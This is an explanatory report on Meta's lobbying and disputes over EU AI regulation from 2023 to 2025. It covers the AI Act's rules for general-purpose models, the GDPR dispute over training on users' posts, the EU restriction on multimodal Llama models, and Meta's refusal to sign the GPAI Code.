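# Meta and EU AI regulation, 2023–2025: from negotiation to open refusal

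## What did Meta ask for while the AI Act was being negotiated?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also develops Llama, a family of AI models that anyone can download. In 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the law, Meta sent European governments a long set of proposed amendments. In 2025, it publicly refused to sign the GPAI Code, a voluntary code for complying with the finished law.

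### A law about uses, and models with many uses

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by how risky their uses were. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put strict requirements on "high-risk" uses like hiring and law enforcement. A company selling software to screen job applicants, for example, would have to manage risks, keep logs and document its system. Some other systems, such as chatbots, would only have to be identified as AI. Most AI, such as spam filters, would face no new requirements.

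ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, fitted this scheme badly because its underlying model had no single use. One customer might use the model to build a recipe assistant and another to build a tool for ranking job candidates. The draft law did not make clear how many of the second customer's obligations fell on the model's developer. *Europe’s A.I. Act enters the final stretch* (Meyer, 2023) described lawmakers scrambling to modernise the bill.

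In late 2022, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed extending some high-risk requirements to "general-purpose AI systems" and letting the Commission work out the details later. In March 2023, the European Parliament's two lead members on the file, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, went further and suggested classing systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Two parliamentary committees instead agreed a text on 11 May that created separate duties for "foundation models", meaning large models that developers can adapt to many tasks (Inside Privacy, *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, 2023). The full Parliament approved its position on 14 June.

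Article 28b set out the new duties. A foundation model's developer would have to show how it had dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was machine-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that a foundation model would not generally count as high-risk unless someone built it directly into a high-risk system. But Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* pointed out that the Article 28b duties applied regardless of risk category. The duties also covered models under open-source licences.

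That last feature affected Meta directly. In July 2023, a month after Parliament's vote, the company released Llama 2 with open weights, meaning it published the model's trained parameters so that others could run the model on their own machines and modify it. A developer that sells access to a model through its own servers can monitor how customers use it and cut them off, but Meta can't do either once the weights are public. Rules on deployment would have left most of the compliance work to companies and developers building products on Llama, whereas Article 28b required Meta to do it before release.

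Meta presented open release as a public good. In a later submission to the New South Wales parliament, for example, it cited Meditron, a medical language model that researchers at Yale and the Swiss university EPFL had built on Llama 2 to help guide clinical decisions. Meta also had a commercial stake, since every duty on publishing weights would make its way of distributing models more expensive in Europe.

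### How Meta took part

Meta was involved in EU AI regulation before ChatGPT was released. It responded to public consultations and ran Open Loop, a programme that tests draft rules with companies before lawmakers finish them. According to Open Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the EU exercise involved over 60 participants from more than 50 companies, with the government of Estonia and Malta's digital innovation authority as partners. Participants worked through selected provisions of the 2021 draft, such as those on risk management, data quality and technical documentation, and reported where they had difficulty. The programme produced five reports between November 2022 and June 2023.

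Its main finding was that most participants considered the provisions they tested clear and feasible, which is somewhat at odds with Meta's later complaints. Participants also wanted firmer definitions, more guidance on assessing risk and a better account of who in the supply chain is responsible for what. But the 2021 draft contained no duties for foundation models, so we can't infer from this result whether companies would have found Article 28b workable.

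Open Loop also states that the final Act incorporated many of its key recommendations, including regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings in which companies can test AI) and obligations tailored to risk. This is weak evidence of influence, because the Commission's draft already included sandboxes and risk levels before the programme tested it. Open Loop does show that Meta was willing to spend money on making the draft law work better, in public and alongside two member states.

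Most of what is known about the less public side of the lobbying comes from *Byte by byte*, which Corporate Europe Observatory published in November 2023, during the talks. The Observatory is an interested party that wants Brussels to restrict the technology industry's access to lawmakers. Its earlier report, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), describes it as a "research and campaign group" working against disproportionate corporate influence on EU policy. However, the Observatory's counts come from official meeting registers, and it obtained many of the lobbying papers through freedom of information requests.

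According to Corporate Europe Observatory's press release, 66% of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held on the Act in 2023 were with corporate interests (185 of 277), as were 86% of those held by senior Commission officials (84 of 97). Civil society groups had about one in ten of the Parliament meetings and twelve of the Commission meetings.

These numbers cover industry as a whole, including trade associations and European firms, so they are weak evidence about Meta in particular. The Observatory identified the Parliament meetings by searching the register for words related to AI, so some may have had little to do with the Act. The register also includes only what members chose to record up to mid-October. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had by far the most meetings with members of Parliament, while Meta stands out in the Observatory's account for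 the paper it sent.

### The September 2023 paper

By September the Act had reached its trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a law's final text. Negotiators work from a four-column table, with one column for each institution's version and a fourth for the compromise. Meta sent member states a 134-page document in the same format. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the first three columns reproduced the institutions' positions and the fourth was headed "Meta's suggestion". Meta supplied replacement wording for dozens of articles and sub-articles and gave a reason for each change.

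An official who agreed with Meta on some point could have copied its wording straight into the working text. The Observatory fairly objects that rights groups lack the staff to produce anything comparable. Meta's redrafting of sub-articles also strongly suggests that at this stage it expected to live under the law, not reject it outright.

Meta's first choice was no separate regime for foundation models. The Act would then have stayed close to the 2021 design, with obligations that depended on how people used a model. The paper also set out fallback positions in case negotiators refused.

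- The first concerned providers that release their models openly, for whom Meta wanted special treatment. This was the fallback that fitted its own business most closely, and it would have helped Meta against OpenAI and Google, whose leading models were closed.
- Transparency was another. It was also the easiest ground on which to find agreement: Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models that was offering the negotiators a compromise of its own, found transparency to be the common focus of the rival proposals for mandatory rules.
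- Where a duty survived, Meta tried to narrow it or strike it out line by line. It argued that the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright", which would have removed the duty to disclose copyrighted training material. It objected to reporting on environmental impact as well.

Meta's request about openness was distinctive, but its competitors otherwise wanted much the same relief and proposed different ways to get it. Microsoft and Google both opposed the copyright disclosure. Microsoft welcomed Parliament's approach as more targeted than the Council's but wanted to delete references to independent experts, and by mid-October it was arguing that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models. Google (2023) told governments to regulate only systems deployed in high-risk applications and said computing power was an unsuitable criterion for deciding which models to regulate.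 It proposed that the Commission and industry draw up a code of practice for the most advanced models.

Meta's senior figures made the same case in public. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, wrote in the *Financial Times* in July 2023 that openness was the best answer to fears about AI. He told the BBC that month that the hype had run ahead of the technology and that models like Llama 2 were in many ways "quite stupid". If he was right, heavy legal obligations on such models would guard against a danger that did not yet exist.

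Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used blunter language than the 134-page table of amendments. In June he signed an open letter in which more than 150 executives and researchers warned that Parliament's text would impose disproportionate costs and liability on European companies. In October he told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI research and development would be "incredibly counterproductive", and accused rival companies of using safety fears to shut out competitors. Meta's public statements in 2023 were already combative, even as its lobbyists negotiated over sub-clauses.

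### France, Germany and Italy

In November the largest obstacle to Parliament's text was a joint position taken by France, Germany and Italy. They favoured what the German AI Association (2023), a trade body, quoted as "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation model developers. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish standard information about their models, but the Act would not impose the binding requirements that Parliament wanted. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and had to find a compromise, still lacked the three governments' support days before the trilogue of 6 December.

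The position overlapped a good deal with Meta's first choice, but the evidence points to domestic industry rather than Meta as its source. France had high hopes for Mistral AI, a start-up founded in May 2023, and Germany for Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral, had helped launch the June letter and argued that the Act would in effect ban European language models.

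Some of Mistral's founders had worked at Meta, LeCun had signed O's letter, and Corporate Europe Observatory mentions a French committee on AI where O and Mistral's Arthur Mensch sat with representatives of Google and Meta. These links don't show that Meta shaped the joint position. The governments had their own reasons for it, including a wish to build up competitors to companies like Meta.

### What the Act ended up requiring

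The institutions reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023 that combined parts of the Council's and Parliament's positions. Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) observed that the deal kept the Council's vocabulary, replacing "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models" (GPAI models). Parliament got binding duties in two tiers, which the final text places in Articles 53 and 55.

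Article 53 applies to GPAI providers in general. They must write technical documentation, provide it to the authorities on request, and give companies building on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rightsholders' decisions to opt out of having their work used. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

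Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. They must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) notes that providers of other GPAI models have no comparable duties to monitor a model or report incidents once it is on the market.

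Open-source providers received a partial exemption. They need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. If their model has systemic risk, they "are not exempt from any of their obligations", according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*. The presidency of the Council of the EU had already proposed this limit in the last weeks of bargaining, when it asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models that posed no systemic risk.

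So a great deal depends on where systemic risk begins. The Act presumes it once the computation used to train a model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the line. For the usual kind of language model there is a standard estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

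Tokens are the word fragments a model reads during training. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, hence the six. Llama 2's largest version had 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.4 × 10^23

That is about a twelfth of the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

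6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta's own paper on the Llama 3 models gives the same figure, nearly four times the threshold. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* cites an August 2024 count, based on outside estimates, in which Llama 3.1 405B was one of only eight models worldwide above the threshold. An exemption with this threshold would have covered Meta's best released model when the company wrote its amendments, but not by the time the Act entered into force.

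Even below the threshold, Meta's claim on the exemption was open to dispute, because the Act reserves it for models under a free and open-source licence. Llama's licence requires companies to ask Meta for separate permission if their services had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. In a letter, the Open Source Initiative (2025) objected to this requirement, and to a ban on using Llama to train other AI systems, as restrictions designed to hold off competitors. Meta had relaxed the training ban with Llama 3.1. If regulators took the same view, Meta would owe the full set of Article 53 duties for Llama models of any size.

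### What Meta got

Meta did not get its first choice, as the Act regulates general-purpose models separately and holds their developers responsible for them whatever customers do later. It did win a meaningful exemption for open-source models, but the exemption excludes the kind of model Meta's own research was heading towards. Meta lost on copyright, where both duties apply even to exempt open-source providers. It partly succeeded on energy use, because providers must record a model's known or estimated consumption, but in technical documentation that exempt providers don't have to write.

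The regime as a whole relies heavily on disclosure, which was closer to Meta's fallback than to the external vetting that negotiators had considered in October. *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act* classifies 87% of the Act's 31 requirements for foundation model developers as disclosures, only one of which must be made to the public. That one was still awkward for a company worried about revealing its training data to competitors and litigants.

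It is unclear how much of this was Meta's doing. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had lobbied hard and stood to gain from the same exemption, as did independent open-source developers. LeCun welcomed the news in December, sharing a *Washington Post* report that said the deal gave "broad exemptions" to open-source models but did not mention the systemic-risk limit.

Meta's official reaction in 2024 was mild. When Parliament adopted the final text in March, Marco Pancini, Meta's head of EU affairs, said that Europe should not lose sight of AI's potential for innovation and competition, and that openness was key to both. He did not call the law unworkable or suggest that Meta would stay outside it. In a later, undated interview with the law firm Hogan Lovells, Meta's representative was more critical, complaining that the legislation adopted since 2019 had not created a business-friendly environment.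 The representative urged Europe to focus instead on the economic opportunity in AI, including applications built on open models such as Meta's.

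## Why did Meta hold back AI products from the EU in 2024 and stay out of the AI Pact?

Meta's disputes with EU regulators in 2024 were mostly about privacy law, not the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models would not take effect until August 2025, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on the use of personal data, already applied to Meta's plan to train its models on what Europeans had posted on Facebook and Instagram.

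### The pause in training on Europeans' posts

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal bases, such as consent, to process personal data. Meta relied on another, "legitimate interests", which lets a company process people's data without asking their permission if it needs the data for a legitimate purpose and their rights don't outweigh that purpose. In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, a post on Meta's newsroom site, Fratta (2024) called this the most appropriate basis for processing public data at the scale AI training requires.

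Meta planned to train AI on adults' public posts, comments, photos and captions unless they objected. Private messages with friends and family were excluded. From 22 May it sent more than two billion notifications and emails linking to an objection form. Meta promised to honour every objection, but only people who objected before training began could be sure of keeping their data out.

On 6 June the privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in 11 European countries. noyb (2024) argued that Meta needed users' consent, and that the EU's Court of Justice had already rejected legitimate interests as a basis for Meta's use of personal data in advertising. It also complained that the objection form was hard to find and required users to give personal reasons, and that users seemed unable to remove their data later. It asked the authorities to use an urgency procedure,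 which allows a temporary ban, before Meta's new privacy policy took effect on 26 June.

noyb and Meta were partly arguing about different things. noyb read the policy as permitting Meta to use almost everything it had collected since 2007, including non-public data, for any kind of AI. Meta described a much narrower plan for its language models. If the policy did allow more than Meta planned to do, users had to rely on Meta to keep to its plan.

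Meta paused its plans on 14 June, saying that the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, had requested the delay on behalf of the other European authorities. Meta called this "a step backwards for European innovation" and pointed out that the authorities had known about the plans since March. The regulator's statement, *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause".

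The regulator said that it raised concerns and Meta then stopped, though some news reports described an order or a ruling. No authority had found the plan either lawful or unlawful, but Norway's had called its legality doubtful.

The pause also delayed Meta AI, the company's chatbot assistant. Meta said it could not launch the assistant in Europe for the time being because, without local data, it could offer only "a second-rate experience". The regulator's request did not bar Meta from offering an assistant trained on other data, so this was a judgement about quality. noyb replied the same day that Meta could bring its AI to Europe by asking users for valid consent, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Meta’s AI Arriving in Europe*.

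### The multimodal Llama models

A month later Meta held back a product from EU developers too. On 17 July it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2024) that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles both images and text, but not in the EU, because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta named no law, and heise online's *Meta* said it was unclear which one was responsible. Axios, which also spoke to a Meta representative, reported that the problem was training on European users' data under the GDPR, not the AI Act.

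Meta's other releases support Axios's account. Meta said that a larger, text-only Llama would still be available in the EU, and later that month it released Llama 3.1 405B, which was well above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. If Meta had been trying to avoid the Act, it would have held back this model.

Meta also planned to release the multimodal model in the United Kingdom, which kept a nearly identical version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Meta's representative said that EU regulators were taking much longer to interpret the same kind of rules. The British regulator had also made requests in June, so the contrast partly supports Meta's complaint about slow and uncertain enforcement. It also weakens any claim that the text of the GDPR made the release impossible.

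The GDPR explanation doesn't account for why Meta treated models that interpret images differently from text models, since it could have trained either kind with or without public posts. Its June plan included public photos and captions, which would be more useful for a model that interprets images. That may explain the difference, but this is an inference.

Llama 3.2 came out on 25 September 2024 with the restriction in its legal terms. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants a worldwide right to use, copy, modify and distribute the models, and makes a separate use policy part of the contract. For the multimodal models only, Meta's *USE POLICY* withdraws that right from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* records that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, also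 carried a notice that Meta had disallowed downloads in the EU.

The exclusion was narrower than Meta's July statement had suggested. Llama 3.2's text-only models remained available, and the policy exempted end users of products that contained a multimodal model. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* sets out the other limits:

- A company based outside the EU could build a product on the multimodal models and sell it to customers in the EU.
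- It could do so even if it was the subsidiary of an EU company, provided that the EU company took no part in development or distribution.
- It could have developers in its own EU office do the work.
- An EU resident whom a non-EU company employed directly could use the models for that job, but not for a personal project.

So a start-up in Berlin could not build on Llama's image-reading models, while an American competitor could, even if it had engineers and customers in Berlin. In July, Axios had expected that the decision might also stop companies outside Europe from offering such products there, but the final terms allowed it. The restriction fell on European developers, whose interests Meta said it was defending.

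The terms also fit the privacy dispute only loosely. Norway applies the GDPR and was one of the countries where noyb complained, yet the clause names only the European Union. And if the worry was that a model might contain Europeans' personal data, the exemption for end users still let that model reach Europeans through someone else's product.

Meta kept the clause in later versions. It had no practical effect in Llama 3.3 because the model handled only text, as a Meta representative confirmed to a user (ptrdvn, *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*). Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the wording, changing only the version number. The clause mattered a great deal for Llama 4, because both models that Meta released in April 2025 could process images and EU developers had no text-only alternative in that version.

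The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models* reported that Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" surrounding the AI Act. If so, Meta was now citing a different law as the reason for the same clause. However, the Act does not appear in the quoted words, so The Decoder may have made that link itself.

### The op-ed and the open letter

In August 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the argument in *The Economist* with Daniel Ek, chief executive of the Swedish music service Spotify. In *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI*, Zuckerberg and Ek (2024) argued that open models would spread AI's benefits beyond a few large companies and let institutions keep control of their data. They wrote that Europe had the most to gain because it had more open-source developers than America, but that "fragmented" regulation and inconsistent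 enforcement stood in the way.

Zuckerberg and Ek also objected to "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms". The op-ed never names the AI Act, though the phrase sounds like a description of it. The only example it develops is the GDPR. They wrote that regulators had told Meta to delay its training because the regulators could not agree on how to proceed, not because Meta had violated any law. They cited the multimodal Llama as proof that Europe was already losing out as a result.

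The example fits a complaint about enforcement better than one about pre-emptive rules, because the GDPR was already law and the objection to Meta's plan concerned real people's data. They had a point about enforcement. In September the Irish regulator itself asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for a formal opinion. It later said it had wanted clearer, harmonised answers on AI training across Europe.

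In September, Meta, Spotify, the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson and others signed an open letter to EU leaders. They wrote that Europe had become less competitive and less innovative than other regions, and urged it to end "inconsistent regulatory decision making". According to GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*, the letter concentrated on open-source and multimodal models, both priorities for Meta. The signatories complained that interventions by data protection authorities had created "huge uncertainty" about which data companies could use to train AI.

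Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, was puzzled by how vague it was. He said the signatories objected to inconsistent regulation across the EU, not to regulation itself, but "they don't elaborate on that at all". He also noticed that Meta was the only big AI developer to sign. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

Wallsten's criticism is fair for the AI Act and the EU's other technology laws, since the letter did not explain how they conflicted, but it is less fair for the GDPR. Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that the GDPR is unclear about scraping data from the web, and that authorities in countries such as the Netherlands and France had reached slightly different conclusions. That is a real inconsistency, but it concerns web scraping, while Meta's dispute was about posts on its own platforms.

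### Did Europe lose access to open models?

In their op-ed, Zuckerberg and Ek predicted that European organisations would lose access to the latest open-source technology. This came true for Meta's multimodal Llama models because Meta itself withheld them. The op-ed cites no other developer that withheld an open model from Europe.

Meta's later releases are a better test. On 10 August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that excludes no region. In *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026), Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, called the new models "markedly different from Llama, from a licensing perspective". Almost two years after Llama 3.2, developers in the EU could therefore use an open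 Meta model that handled images, with both the GDPR and the AI Act still in force.

This doesn't prove that Meta's 2024 complaint was baseless. Data protection authorities had since issued the guidance Meta had asked for, and a company may reasonably wait for guidance before taking a legal risk. But the evidence supports a narrower claim than the op-ed's. Uncertainty about the GDPR gave one company a reason to delay, and that company chose to put most of the burden on European developers.

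### The AI Pact

On 25 September 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.2, the European Commission announced the first signatories of the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to start applying the AI Act's principles before they became binding. The Pact was the only issue between Meta and the EU over AI that year that concerned the Act itself.

The pledges were light. The European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) lists three core ones: adopt an AI governance strategy and work towards complying with the Act, identify systems that the Act would probably class as high-risk, and promote AI literacy among staff. More than half of the signatories also made extra pledges, for example on human oversight or labelling deepfakes. Bustamante's *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact* (2024) describes much heavier commitments, including bans on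 some biometric systems, but the Commission's list has no such bans.

Stieffatre, in *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*, counted 115 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta and the French start-up Mistral were missing. Apple, Anthropic and TikTok had not signed either, according to Cuthbertson (2024), in *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact*. Because such a mixed group stayed out, absence alone is weak evidence of a company's attitude to the Act.

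Explaining Meta's decision to stay out of the AI Pact, a spokesperson told Cuthbertson that the company welcomed "harmonised EU rules", was focusing on complying with the AI Act and did not rule out joining the pact later. The spokesperson also repeated what Meta's head of EU affairs had said in March about innovation and competition.

This is a weak reason for not signing, because the first pledge was itself to work towards compliance and would hardly have distracted Meta from it. Still, Meta did not criticise the pledges or say that the Commission had overstepped, as it would over the GPAI Code ten months later. Headlines that called Meta's abstention a snub or a refusal overstated it. The Commission reacted calmly, and its spokesperson Thomas Régnier said that private companies were entitled to make their own decisions.

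Companies could join the Pact at any time until the Act fully applied. Meta does not appear to have announced that it joined, but the Commission kept adding names to its list after September 2024, so the lack of an announcement does not quite rule out that it joined later.

### How the withholdings ended

The privacy dispute was the first to progress. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board issued its opinion, which gave national authorities general criteria for judging whether a company had developed and deployed an AI model lawfully, and left them to apply the criteria to particular companies. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta then reassessed its plan, submitted new documents and planned to begin training on 27 May 2025.

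In March 2025, Meta launched a limited version of Meta AI in the EU, with only text chat at first. The launch came about two months before Meta restarted training on Europeans' posts, which fits poorly with its June 2024 claim that it needed this training to offer an acceptable product.

The new training plan still relied on legitimate interests and required users to opt out, but its safeguards had changed. The Irish regulator listed a longer notice period, an easier objection form that worked inside the apps and across Europe, filters on the training data and the models' output, and updated risk assessments. Several of these changes, including the easier form, answered complaints noyb had made in 2024. The regulator did not declare the plan lawful. It said it would keep monitoring and required Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked, with the report expected in October 2025.

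Opponents tried to stop the training in May. noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on 14 May, and a German consumer association asked a court in Cologne for an injunction. Forbrukerrådet (2025), the Norwegian Consumer Council, cited both in a letter to Meta, arguing that the company had not shown that it needed the data or that its interest outweighed users' rights. On 23 May the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused the injunction, finding on a preliminary assessment that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. The ruling allowed training to start four days later, but it came in summary proceedings, so a full trial could still reach a different result.

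The order of events suggests that the restart was tied to the GDPR, since the regulator's concerns led to the pause and the Board's opinion led to the revised plan. *European regulators move to relax some AI Act rules* instead presents the restart as Meta's response to a looser regulatory climate around the AI Act.

The most recent case is Muse, an AI agent that can do tasks such as drafting emails or booking travel across a user's connected accounts. It launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, then in Canada, and in the United Kingdom in November, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December.

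A three-month gap is weak evidence that EU law was the obstacle, because British users, to whom neither the AI Act nor the EU's Digital Markets Act applies, got Muse only on 24 November. *Meta Muse* (Schock, 2026) notes that the Commission confirmed in late November that Meta had told it of the launch, but that the Commission did not approve the product.

Muse also keeps the opt-out approach that started the dispute in 2024. The setting that lets Meta use people's interactions to improve its models is on by default, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026). Users can switch it off, and Meta says it does not train on interactions that contain private messages.

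Meta AI therefore reached the EU at least nine months late, and Muse about three months late. Meta never released the multimodal models in Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 to EU developers under its standard terms. Muse Glimmer gave those developers a newer model to use in August 2026, but Meta's FAQ still listed the restriction on the older ones.

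## Why did Meta refuse the Code of Practice in 2025, and what happened afterwards?

On 10 July 2025, the Commission published the GPAI Code, which covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Eight days later, Meta announced that it would not sign. Meta had been warning for more than five months that it might refuse.

### How the experts drafted the Code

Independent experts wrote the Code, and the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, ran the process. The experts chaired four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on aspects of systemic risk. They released drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each before finalizing the text. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported nearly 1,000 participants.

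Meta had better access to the drafters than most other participants. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, the AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations to the process but invited model developers to separate workshops with the working group chairs. The reported invitees included Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms plans for a developer workshop in the week of 20 January 2025.

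Other participants had to submit their questions in advance through a polling tool and could not unmute themselves in meetings. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Google nonetheless complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered developers. That may be true, but headcount is a poor measure of who could talk to the drafters directly.

### What the Code requires, and what signing brings

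Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to general-purpose models of any size. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter sets out what a developer's copyright policy should contain, including how its web crawlers should treat sites that have opted out of AI training.

The safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk, a category that included Llama 3.1 405B. Developers must write a safety framework and test each model for dangers such as helping people build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. They must then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and report their reasoning to the AI Office.

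On 1 August 2025 the Commission confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission then focuses on checking whether they follow it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties but must prove compliance in another way. The European Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. The company may also get more requests for information and for access to its models.

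Signing the code is a fairly loose commitment. Companies can sign individual chapters and withdraw at any time, and the AI Office said it would treat new signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to comply fully.

### Meta's objections to the drafts

In early 2025 Meta wrote a confidential lobbying paper on the second draft of the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the paper as calling the draft "regulatory overreach" that "poses a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU".

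Joel Kaplan, who had replaced Nick Clegg as Meta's head of global affairs that January, made the dispute public on 4 February at a Meta event in Brussels. He called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said it created unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source models, according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025). Euronews (2025) quoted him as saying that "as it stands today, Meta wouldn't sign up to the current draft". This left room for Meta to sign a different draft and gave the drafters a reason to make concessions, since a code without the main developers would have been of little use.

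These statements give little detail. Two other papers on the second draft, both in the German parliament's lobbying register, are more specific about what the industry disliked. Neither names its author, so they can't be read as Meta's own list of objections.

- *Outside evaluators.* *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* objected to giving external evaluators engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access to models. It preferred looser arrangements such as bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults.
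- *Copyright.* The same paper wanted to delete two measures because they would make developers prove their compliance proactively. Corporate Europe Observatory found very similar wording in papers by Google and Microsoft.
- *Disclosure.* *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* objected to exact parameter counts, details of training infrastructure and reports every six months. It also complained that the draft revived ideas lawmakers had "debated and rejected" while negotiating the Act.

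The third draft, which arrived almost a month late, gave the industry much of what it had asked for. It replaced a duty to carry out copyright checks on datasets obtained from others with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information about them. It also moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that developers had to assess to a list they might need to consider, a change Google and Microsoft had requested in identical words. The final Code dropped the measure on other parties' datasets. The text Meta refused was considerably softer than the one it had attacked in February.

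### Kaplan's two claims

Kaplan announced the refusal in a LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He objected that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He did not identify any of the measures, so readers have to test his claims against the texts of the Code and the Act.

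| Subject | AI Act | GPAI Code |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Article 53: have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs | Obey machine-readable opt-outs, keep crawlers off known piracy sites, limit infringing output, accept complaints |
| Evaluation | Article 55: evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Use independent outside evaluators as well as internal ones, with exceptions |
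| Serious incidents | Article 55: report "without undue delay" | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The Code's rule on evaluation is Meta's best evidence that the Code exceeds the Act. Article 55 doesn't specify who must do the testing, and the Act's non-binding preamble mentions both internal and independent external testing. The Code makes outside evaluators the default. A developer is exempt only if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Negotiators considered external vetting in 2023 but did not require it in the Act, so Meta could reasonably object to its return in the Code.

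The copyright chapter is more mixed. The measure on opt-outs follows directly from Article 53. The measures on infringing output and complaints have no counterpart in its wording, although a policy for complying with copyright law could hardly leave out models that reproduce protected works. The chapter is also narrower than some coverage suggested. Its measure on piracy sites applies to web crawling, not to every way of obtaining a dataset, whereas ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* described the Code as asking companies not to train on pirated material.

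So Kaplan was partly right that the Code goes beyond the Act, but "far beyond the scope" is an exaggeration, because the measures in the table all elaborate on duties the Act already imposes.

His claim about legal uncertainty is weaker. A developer relying only on the Act has to guess what "undue delay" means, whereas the Code gives a number of days. After refusing to sign, Meta still had the same duty to report incidents, but without the Commission's agreed interpretation of it.

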